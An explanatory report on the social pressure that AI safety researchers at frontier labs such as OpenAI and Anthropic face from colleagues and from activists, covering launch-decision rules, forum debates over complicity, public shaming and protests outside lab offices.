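# Social pressure on safety staff at AI companies from activists and from colleagues

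## Who the safety staff are and which groups judge them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. All three employ safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's models. Safety staff work beside colleagues who build and sell the products. Many also belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, forums and campaigners worried about catastrophic harm from AI. People in both groups have opinions about what a good safety researcher would do, and these can conflict. Some colleagues want faster launches, while some people in the community think the launches should not happen at all.

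### What the staff do and who decides on a launch

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, lists the main safety roles. Some staff do alignment research, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers intend, or interpretability, the study of what goes on inside it. Others identify ways a model could cause harm and test for them, for example by checking whether it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. These tests are called evaluations. Other staff write the company's rules for releasing models or work on regulation, and security staff protect the trained model from theft. Much of this work ends up in safety reports, which the labs publish in some form.

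The labs also publish rules for who decides on a launch, but readers can't learn from those rules how often anyone argues.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Staff test new models against two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision. Company leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can act without the panel, which cannot block a decision by delaying. The board of directors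 can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and according to OpenAI's 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, it can also delay a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 still refers readers to the same decision rules.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how directly a test result can affect a launch. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. The findings changed what OpenAI had to do before it could release its most capable model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged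 that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model with protections that it described in its *Safety overview* (2026) as significantly stronger. These announcements are the company's own and leave out any internal disagreements.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The CEO and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already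 pose. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which means many coworkers see a safety researcher's judgement.

Staff at Google DeepMind write a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) allowed general release only if a corporate governance body approved the case, and Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum approves model releases.

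In all three companies, then, safety staff supply the evidence but someone else decides, which puts them in an awkward position. A product manager with a release date to meet knows that their results might change it. A campaigner who thinks a model should never have been released can find their work in the report published with it, although most safety staff had no vote on the release.

### Why two groups have a claim on them

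Safety staff have the usual ties to their employer, a salary and a contract, and they also receive shares. Pay at the labs often rewards people for staying, and according to 80,000 Hours, some employees stay longer than they think they should.

The safety community's claim to judge these staff is more unusual, and it starts with recruitment. 80,000 Hours has recommended safety jobs at the labs for years. Its page *What should you do next?* still begins with a question about whether visitors work at a frontier AI company or expect to soon. In its guide, 80,000 Hours also tells people who take such a job to stay in touch with the safety community, so that their views do not drift towards those of their coworkers, and to keep friends whose incomes do not depend on the company's success. Those contacts are meant to provide some outside judgement when staff decide whether to stay or leave.

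Some safety staff also live and socialise with people from their field. The essay *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, from August 2026, describes how easy it is in the San Francisco Bay Area to work with people from the field, live with them, and spend the weekend with friends from the same circle. Its writer had spent the summer at Constellation, a workplace that many of the main AI safety organisations share. This is one person's account of one intense setting, but Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are consistent with it. Reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with an employee. Companies commonly worry about relatives, but the clause about housemates suggests that people in the field often live together.

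The groups also have financial ties. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses these ties in a footnote to its career guide.

Safety staff can face what social scientists call stigma and role conflict. Stigma is a mark that leads others to discount or avoid a person because of their group or role, as when neighbours stop sending invitations after learning that a newcomer is a debt collector. Role conflict arises when the groups a person must answer to in a role expect incompatible things, as when a manager wants a shift supervisor to keep the crew late and the crew expects the supervisor to get them home. Either can occur without the other. A researcher whose old friends have become distant may have no trouble at work, and another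 whose friends all approve may still have to choose between a manager's deadline and a test that needs another week.

### From the inside strategy to the split

For most of its history, the AI safety community tried to change AI from within, by taking jobs at the labs, in government or at think tanks and pressing for caution there. The news site Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, calls this the "inside game". The argument for it was that labs have the strongest models and the most computing power, so safety research may go better inside, and that a person who writes the rules for releases needs access to the people who will follow them. Transformer credits insiders with winning substantial computing power for alignment research. An early version of the career guide, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance of "shaping the lab's approach to governance,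 security, and standards" among the advantages.

Insiders who lost confidence in one lab could start another. In 2021, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, partly over differences about safety.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the labs grew into large commercial companies over the following years. In autumn 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. After employees threatened to quit, Altman returned and most of the board left. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, citing a lack of support. The company had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

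These events changed the advice. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) announced a revised guide and wrote that the past year had made them more concerned about work at frontier companies. The guide no longer lists the chance to shape a lab's standards among the main advantages. According to the guide, a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though it can be a bonus. The overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours still thinks that some safety jobs at the labs are among the most useful anywhere, but it lists as a drawback the stress of repeatedly asking whether one's own role does harm.

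The attorneys general of California and Delaware later allowed OpenAI to change from a nonprofit-controlled company into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained in return. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making decisions about safety and security.

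Anthropic has changed its central promise. The first version of its scaling policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy's firm commitments to delay have depended on what competitors do. Anthropic's reason is worth considering: if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. But anyone who joined in 2023 because of the original promise now works under a different one.

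Meanwhile, part of the community had turned to public campaigning. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a separate protest group, opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some in the community still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", but De Simone thinks they are all in the same race. That view leads easily to the charge of complicity, which is that working at a frontier lab, even on safety, helps it build something dangerous. The forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* faults the careers advice group 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' records.

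AI safety experts hold mixed views rather than forming two solid camps. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Some cited support for the leading AI companies, which they said had fed a race between those companies, while others cited the call for a pause, which they thought unhelpful. McLean chose the interviewees partly for diversity of opinion, so the answers show that both views existed among experts but are weak evidence of how common either was.

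### What the evidence can show

Most of the direct evidence about pressure on safety staff is material that people chose to publish. A forum or social media post is good evidence of what its writer thinks and of the tone critics take with lab employees, but it is weak evidence of how many people agree, and it doesn't show whether the employees read it or cared.

Resignation statements come closer to the experience, since they give a named person's reasons at a known date. But they come only from people who left, usually those with enough standing to attract attention. Before May 2024, according to the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025), OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a former employer, or lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A polite or silent departure from those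 years may therefore reflect the contract more than the person's opinion.

News reports can draw on several people who will only speak anonymously. A reporter can check their accounts against each other, but readers usually cannot. Reporters also look for conflict, so teams that get along with their product colleagues are mostly missing from the record.

The most systematic evidence is about people in related jobs. Researchers have interviewed many responsible-AI practitioners, who are company employees working on fairness, privacy or other social effects of AI products. Some researchers have interviewed AI engineers more broadly, as in the study behind the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*. These interviews are good evidence of how pressure from colleagues works from day to day. It is a matter of judgement whether the findings also apply to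 people who work on catastrophic risk at a frontier lab, since few of the interviewees are likely to have had friends protesting outside their office.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey of lab safety staff about social pressure. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but about their attitudes to AI. A smaller survey, cited in the August 2026 essay, covered about 80 people in AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, of whom 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 59% reported burnout. The respondents selected themselves, and the figures do not separate lab employees from other respondents or the effects of social pressure from those of overwork. A request for participants titled *“Prestige Tax”* invites junior staff at AI safety organisations to answer questions about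 self-censorship, but it contains no findings.

The closest attempt comes from AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. With Coventry University, it designed an anonymous survey for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The survey covers employees' concerns and what stops them from speaking up, which is only part of the subject. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have released results. It told Transformer, for the article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal channels for whistleblowers.

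## The charge of complicity and the replies to it

Holly Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people who had joined a frontier lab in the hope of making it safer that they were deluded and should quit. She posted this on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of whom have taken safety jobs at the labs. Readers gave the post a score of 2, and gave 52 to a reply by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who called the advice overstated and probably harmful if taken literally.

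The complicity charge combines several claims: that safety research speeds up the company's products, that it makes the company look good, that safety researchers have no power over the company, and that working there clouds their judgment. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Most of the evidence on them comes from forum posts, the comments under those posts and one long interview.

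### Whether safety research speeds up the products

Safety methods often have commercial uses. The 2024 post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* points out that techniques for inspecting a model, or for getting it to do what its developers want, also help engineers turn it into a product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which made chatbots much easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can also be useful to product teams, because engineers can train the model to score higher on them.

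The post adds that findings about what a model might be able to do can give other researchers ideas for building such a model. It also argues that safety methods cannot catch up while other engineers keep making the models larger and connecting them to more systems, and it warns that managers can move safety researchers onto product work. The only example of such a move is a rumour that Google had done this to researchers at DeepMind. The writer heard it through at least two other people and could not confirm it.

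Defenders of lab work mostly accept that the two kinds of research overlap, but they reply that a rule against any overlap would end the research altogether, much as a ban on all carbon emissions would end research on solar panels. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that parts of the safety community had been too fastidious about the risk of such overlap, though he saw arguments on both sides. He also granted that Anthropic's researchers had sped up AI in the past, for instance through the work of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on early GPT models.

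In the comments under Elmore's post, one person found it surprising that the labs would pay safety people so much if they weren't helping. Another answered that they could be helping the company make money without making it any more cautious. High pay suggests that the work is useful to the company, but doesn't show in what way. To find out, someone would have to trace techniques from safety teams into products, then estimate how much later the companies would have found them without those teams. Human feedback is easy to trace into products, but estimating how much later companies would have found it is mostly guesswork.

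### Whether safety staff make the company look better

Critics call it safety-washing when a company uses safety work to look more careful than it is. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a reputation for taking safety seriously helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how this can work even when a company's leaders are frank about danger. They warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present the company's safety research as a reason to let them build it before somebody worse does.

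A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. If that is right, outsiders read a flattering selection of the company's research and may think better of the company than its own researchers do. But this is an anonymous account of one company, and it doesn't include how many papers the reviewers stopped.

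One of Carlsmith's concerns about joining Anthropic is that people will read his decision as a stronger endorsement than it is, and trust the company too much as a result. He thinks the decision should count as some endorsement, since he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt joining some of its competitors. He tried to limit the effect by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that he worries more about AI escaping human control than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He criticised the company's past use of secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped. He also wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in the extinction or disempowerment of humanity.

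Carlsmith wrote about joining Anthropic in very unflattering terms, but Elmore still thinks his hiring helped the company. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI US member who hosts a podcast about the risk of AI catastrophe, interviewed her in 2026 for *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She suggested that employees felt better about being at Anthropic once someone so well liked had joined. She offered no evidence from inside the company, but far more people will have heard that Carlsmith joined than will have read what he wrote about it.

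Cotton-Barratt was glad that Google DeepMind had published its recent work on safety, and thought the same paper from an unaffiliated group would have had much less effect on public debate. Elmore called such papers "toothless" and assumed they did not guide Google's strategy. Both could be right, since a paper can inform public debate without changing the company's strategy.

### Whether one employee can steer a large company

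Elmore, who now objects to safety jobs at the labs, thought in 2016 that it was worth putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because the companies were small and newcomers might still shape their standards. She thinks that chance ended around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and were clearly racing each other. The collapse of OpenAI's safety teams over the next two years convinced her that the company regarded them as expendable. In her view, one recruit cannot redirect a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors, and is much more likely to be changed by it.

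A commenter called Jason took no side but argued that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. They can't all be right, because the total influence people exert within a group must equal the total they receive. This is a good reason for new employees to be modest about their influence. It doesn't settle whether the job is worthwhile, because a small influence on one important decision may matter more than the large influence others have on the employee over trivial ones.

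Another commenter, calebp, said an insider could steer the company at a critical time, affect how it deploys its models, change colleagues' minds, or warn a government. calebp did not claim that these benefits always outweigh the drawbacks. Critics see several obstacles to warning a government. They argue that labs will probably reserve their most alarming information for senior staff, so a new recruit may never see it. A whistleblower also gets only one real chance, since the company can afterwards keep that person away from sensitive work. And the danger may build up gradually, without any single document that would convince an outsider, which tempts the insider to wait for better proof until it is too late.

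One defender of lab jobs, commenting on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, thought that safety-minded people might do even more good in ordinary engineering jobs. Colleagues can easily dismiss concerns from a safety researcher, whose job is to raise them, but they may listen to an engineer. In its reply to the post, 80,000 Hours also defended some non-safety jobs as a good career step for certain readers. The post's writer thought this made things worse, since those jobs directly help the labs grow.

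The tests of GPT-6 Astra affected its release, which counts against the claim that safety work never affects a decision. But the tests had this effect through a written rule, and other competent testers might have reached the same result. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly did not get the computing power it was promised, even though its leaders were well known. Better evidence that particular people make a difference would be cases in which staff with strong views about safety changed a decision that the rules had left open. Such cases would be hard to see from outside even if they were common.

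Employees may have more power as a group. Elmore told Shapira that some of Anthropic's moves, such as favourable remarks about a pause, seemed designed to keep its employees content. Shapira wondered whether prospective recruits could band together, almost like a union, and refuse to join except on agreed terms. If Elmore is right, the staff have some leverage. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier answer, in 2025, when Jason asked what would happen if all the effective altruists left at once: "almost nothing would change at the labs".

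### Whether the job changes people's views or silences them

The title of Elmore's post warns readers that they "will be corrupted", and she compares the process to slowly boiling a frog. Cotton-Barratt replied that this did not fit the people at the labs and asked what form the corruption was supposed to take. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* suggests one form, in which long hours at a for-profit company, among people on the same pay, make it hard to keep one's perspective. Its supporting story, in which a lab researcher offered to look at the writer's outline of a safety problem but never did, is weak evidence.

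Jason's milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. He argued that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement. Carlsmith more or less agreed. He worried that the company could become an echo chamber and that his salary and shares could make him reluctant to push for anything that would hurt it commercially. He took some comfort from having published his main views before he joined, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he admitted to "some ongoing risk", and he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because his colleagues might be right.

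That refusal is reasonable, but it also shows why the claim is so difficult to test. Someone who changes their mind because of new evidence and someone who changes it because of new friends can give the same explanation and sincerely believe it. Employees who say they never think about their shares when they argue for caution may be telling the truth and still be biased. A better test would be to ask people with offers from the labs the same questions before they decide and again some years later, then compare those who joined with those who declined. Without the earlier answers, a survey could not distinguish people the job had made more optimistic from people who were already optimistic when they took it. Carlsmith's essay records an early answer for one person. In November 2025 he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at ten per cent or more.

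Elmore thinks the greatest harm is silence. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, but she thinks people who have never worked at a lab also keep quiet, because they hope for a job at one, want to cooperate with the people there, or assume that their friends' employers must be all right. Cotton-Barratt accepted that this could happen but thought the pressure was stronger on people who want jobs in AI policy. Cotton-Barratt saw it as a reason for some people, but not everyone, to keep their distance from the labs. A job at a lab can also give someone knowledge and a public audience that they would not otherwise have.

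Carlsmith negotiated the freedom to write about most topics without Anthropic's approval, though he still expected informal pressure. He almost entirely conceded one part of Elmore's complaint, agreeing that Anthropic already employs a large share of the safety community's talent and that this could make people less willing to criticise it. He was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the problem, because the job suited him better than anything he had found elsewhere.

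### Carlsmith's case for working at a company that may do harm

Carlsmith tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the most capable models, share credible evidence of danger and use its influence to support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without the company, though he acknowledges that this thought experiment must also account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any argument that depends on the company making a crippling commercial sacrifice.

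Carlsmith's more important claim is that he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good. As a first approximation, he accepts the critics' reasoning that an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is usually harmful. But a particular employee can prevent more harm than they add. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of harm, and hiring a certain researcher makes it slightly more productive, which adds one more unit. If the researcher also prevents three units, hiring them reduces the total harm by two, even though the company is still harmful overall.

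Many people think it wrong to take part in some projects even when taking part would help, so weighing benefits against harms can't fully settle the moral question. Carlsmith did not try to settle it. He wrote that he knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic, and that their being there seems to him both useful and right. If that intuition is reliable, the harm a company does is not enough on its own to show that nobody should work for it.

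The argument defeats a general rule, but it is little help in judging any particular job, which still requires an honest estimate of the good that the researcher does. It also relies on Carlsmith's judgement of people he knows and admires, and critics expect friendship to distort that sort of judgement.

Elmore calls this type of reasoning the "Anthropic defense", after the Nuremberg defendants' plea that they were following orders. She objects that people who say they must build AI because of what would happen otherwise can make up whatever alternative suits them. The objection has some force, since no one can observe what would have happened if Carlsmith had stayed at Open Philanthropy. But it also applies to her own advice. When she told employees that they could do good "right now by quitting", she too was comparing two outcomes, only one of which could be observed.

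Some readers thought that Carlsmith's own arguments counted against his working at Anthropic. He had written that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. Greg Colbourn replied on the forum that the essay read as a complete justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith must know "deep down" that the job was unconscionable. Colbourn also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious alternative of working for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Richard Chappell saw no self-deception and thought that Carlsmith judged the objections to be weaker than Colbourn did.

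Carlsmith supports a global agreement to hold back superintelligence. He doubts that everyone who cares about safety should work on one, because most proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody then has to do. He also thinks that if one company stopped alone, competitors who intend to continue regardless would not follow. He accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself. Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that the right choice. The essay most needed to answer this question, because an employee who has not decided in advance what would justify leaving can always find a reason to wait.

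### Shaming people by name

Elmore herself responded to Carlsmith's essay by posting the word "Sellout" on X and calling the essay "grade A cope", meaning an elaborate rationalisation. In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, she later quoted the journalist Mordechai Rorvig on the effect of the insult. Rorvig had found the essay anguished and felt some understanding for its writer, but the insult made Rorvig wonder whether that had been too forgiving. Another reader commented that Carlsmith had probably made a bad decision, but asked whether Elmore had explained herself anywhere, since she had not answered the replies to her post.

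There is a serious case for the tactic. A lab offers a safety researcher money, interesting work and prestige. If friends respond with congratulations, only the researcher's own conscience weighs against taking the job, and Elmore thinks Carlsmith's case shows how little a conscience may achieve. She told Shapira that she could not stand to see people praise Carlsmith for listing the objections to a job and then taking it. Agrippa, an anonymous forum user, had felt a similar unease. *Agrippa's shortform* described how people outside the movement react politely ("that sounds neat") to someone whose job is making viruses more dangerous, and Agrippa disliked hearing the same tone about research that makes AI more powerful. Such politeness makes the job seem normal to everyone present.

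In the same interview Elmore went further and compared the labs' employees to the defendants at Nuremberg, whom the Allies tried for crimes that no law had named when they committed them. She suggested that people who knowingly expose the public to catastrophic risk might one day face an international court. She rejected vigilante justice, thought that those who cooperated might escape prison, and said she wanted to persuade people to leave while they still could. Shapira, who agrees with her about most things, disagreed with her about this. He argued that campaigners should persuade lawmakers to ban dangerous development, and that only people who later break the ban should be punished.

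Shaming also tends to shift from people's actions to their motives. Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had taken the job because it was exciting and because nobody was going to punish him. Carlsmith says he took it because it might be the best way for him to help, and no outsider, including Elmore, can check whether that was his real motive.

This problem had come up on the forum well before Carlsmith changed jobs. At a party in the Bay Area, a forum user called Eevee heard someone tease a friend for "selling out" to a large AI organisation, and feared that more such remarks would follow. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked members of the movement not to judge each other's career choices unless invited to. Eevee argued that outsiders rarely know a person's reasons, that people respond badly to advice they did not ask for, and that nobody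 yet knows which approach to safety will work. At another party, someone had verbally attacked Eevee on hearing that Eevee "worked on AI", although the work had nothing to do with the most advanced models.

The plea scored minus 4, even lower than Elmore's post would two years later, partly because many readers took it as a defence of people who make AI more powerful. Most of the replies defended criticism. Jeff Kaufman asked whether Eevee would also keep quiet about a plan to make bird flu spread between mammals. A commenter called levin cited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given heavily to the movement before the company collapsed in a fraud, and thought it could have been very valuable for people with suspicions to confront the staff. Habryka argued that a person's standing in the community should depend partly on their job, and warned that a company can call a job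 "safety" when its main result is more revenue.

However, the same people set limits on how to criticise. Habryka did not want anyone to use an implied social consensus as a weapon, and levin wanted critics to speak politely and then listen to the answer. Larks, who rejected most of Eevee's reasoning, thought "selling out" was a poor description of people who mostly just disagreed about strategy. Eevee later conceded that it was fair to tell lab employees that their approach would fail or that they should consider moving, but still objected to telling them that their choice of employer proved they were not serious about safety. Elmore said almost exactly that to Shapira: "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

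Hostility could also drive away people the field needs. A machine-learning researcher who becomes curious about safety and meets contempt at a first event may not come to a second. Climate activists might be similarly cold to an oil executive interested in cutting emissions. The comparison is disputable, because parts of the climate movement worked closely with scientists and urged the public to listen to them. Nobody in these debates produced figures on how many researchers had stayed away. Organisers could collect some by asking people who attended only once why they did not return.

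Criticism may also discourage openness. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that critics were singling out OpenAI because it had released and said more than other labs, which taught every company to be less open. The same could happen with individuals. Carlsmith published his doubts in a detailed essay, and Colbourn replied with a long list of quotations from it as evidence against him. A researcher who saw this might well change jobs without writing anything. However, calebp praised the essay and asked for more like it, and there are no figures yet on how many recruits explain themselves in public or whether the number is falling.

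### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the dispute is about who would take the job instead. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that the replacement would on average be less skilled and less concerned about safety, while the company would go on using safety for publicity only a little less effectively. The commenter added that an organisation's beliefs drift towards those of its members, so a company that loses the people who worry about safety will become less concerned about it. The post's writer was happy to accept a decline in quality, because nobody would mistake the labs for responsible companies if they had to hire "less talented sketchy-looking people". The writer was also thinking about what a whole community should do, since organisations like 80,000 Hours could make the jobs less respectable by no longer recommending them.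 Elmore expected it to make little difference whether the jobs were refilled or left empty.

Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. With so many people trying to enter the field, someone who cares just as much may well replace a researcher who resigns. That weakens a common reason for staying, and it also means that one resignation does the company little harm. A boycott by the whole community would do more, because it would shrink the pool of applicants. The best evidence would come from teams that lost many people at once, as OpenAI's did in 2024. A study could compare whether later staff tested as thoroughly, published as much bad news and asked for as many delays as those who left. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of new staff from that of growing commercial pressure on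 the company.

The deepest disagreement is about what could make AI safe. Elmore told Cotton-Barratt that she cared about technical research, "but not if it comes at the expense of moral clarity" that training ever larger models is wrong until somebody knows it will be safe. She expects the science to come too late and thinks a treaty is more realistic, because countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons before. On this view, a good safety paper from a lab can do harm because it can make people think the experts have the risks under control.

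Cotton-Barratt thought the public agreement she wanted was out of reach unless something else changed first. Scientists might nearly reach a consensus, ordinary people might become frightened by what AI was doing to their lives, or better tools might help societies reason and cooperate. Research published by the labs would help scientists move toward consensus and would probably help with the tools. A pause would also be harder to agree on than past weapons treaties, because AI is worth so much to the economy. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, is more hopeful about the technical work. In an interview with Wiblin, he described 39 projects he would like to see and said the field, which used to have mostly theory, now has plenty of concrete tasks with clear goals. With so many tasks available, people can do useful work, though they may not finish in time.

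Elmore told Shapira that between 60 and 80 per cent of the American public supports her organisation's positions, depending on the question. Polls like these show that the public is open to her message, but supporting a pause in a survey is much easier than voting for one or paying for it. The sources legislators cite when they propose limits on AI would be more informative. If they mostly rely on the labs' own research, that would support Cotton-Barratt's view, while if they mostly mention letters from constituents, that would support Elmore's. Researchers could also test her fear about false reassurance by showing people the same warning about AI with and without a line about the company's safety team, then asking whether they would support a pause.

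## Protests at the office door

Safety staff can ignore a forum thread about their jobs more easily than a protest outside their office. The protesters can't tell who works on safety, so someone who took the job to make the company more careful hears the same chants as a salesperson. A researcher who agrees with half the signs might hesitate to stop and talk because coworkers may be watching, or might have to walk past a friend in the crowd.

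In early March 2026, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to protest its new contract with the Pentagon. They chanted "Quit your job!" and someone chalked the same words on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a handful of people walking in and out of the building, "studiously avoiding eye contact". The reporter could only assume that they were employees. They may have been ashamed, annoyed or just in a hurry.

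Evidence about these protests comes mostly from news reports and the organisers' own statements. Accounts of what employees thought of them come mainly from protesters who spoke to a few staff.

### Marches and blockades

At most of the larger demonstrations, protesters made demands of chief executives and did not call on staff to resign. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, helps organise the campaign Stop the AI Race. In March 2026, according to Futurism, it brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's headquarters to demand that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly commit to pausing development. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that on 11 July hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race organised the march and had a single demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier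 development if every other lab does the same.

The condition matters to safety staff because they can support it without resigning or accepting that their own work does harm. Carlsmith, for example, supports a global agreement and still works at Anthropic. The narrow demand also attracted people who would have avoided a more general protest. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because of it, and wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that a march against AI in general would not have had the same appeal. The march was on a Saturday, so many employees probably learned of it from the news or from friends who went.

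KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists at an October rally outside OpenAI's headquarters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and new regulation from Congress.

The protest at Anthropic on 19 November 2026 was more confrontational. The company's shares began trading that day, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, while AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the number at around a hundred. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. Some demonstrators blocked the front doors to the lobby, and police arrested four of them, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. A police lieutenant said each would be released with a ticket and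 a court date, Pho reported. Officers then formed a wall around the entrance, so anyone using it that afternoon would have had to pass police as well as protesters.

The event the protesters were denouncing made some people in San Francisco millionaires on paper, and staff with shares had a personal stake in it. A safety researcher could have become much richer that day while a crowd outside accused the company of risking everyone's lives for money.

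One of the protesters, Jacob Coxon, was a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned publicly in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). It is harder for staff to dismiss a former colleague as uninformed than to dismiss a stranger.

At a separate protest in New York on the same day, police arrested at least four people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), the organisers mainly feared that pension savers would lose money if AI shares collapsed. Some protesters also objected to Anthropic's military work. Safety research does little to address either complaint.

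### Hunger strikes

A hunger striker may sit outside the same office door for weeks, next to a sign showing how many days the strike has lasted, whereas a march is over in an afternoon. Trazzi, who tried both, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts little pressure on a company and that a protester has to get attention "by coming every day, by actually being annoying".

Reichstadter began the first of these strikes outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to seek an international halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later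 the company had not responded publicly.

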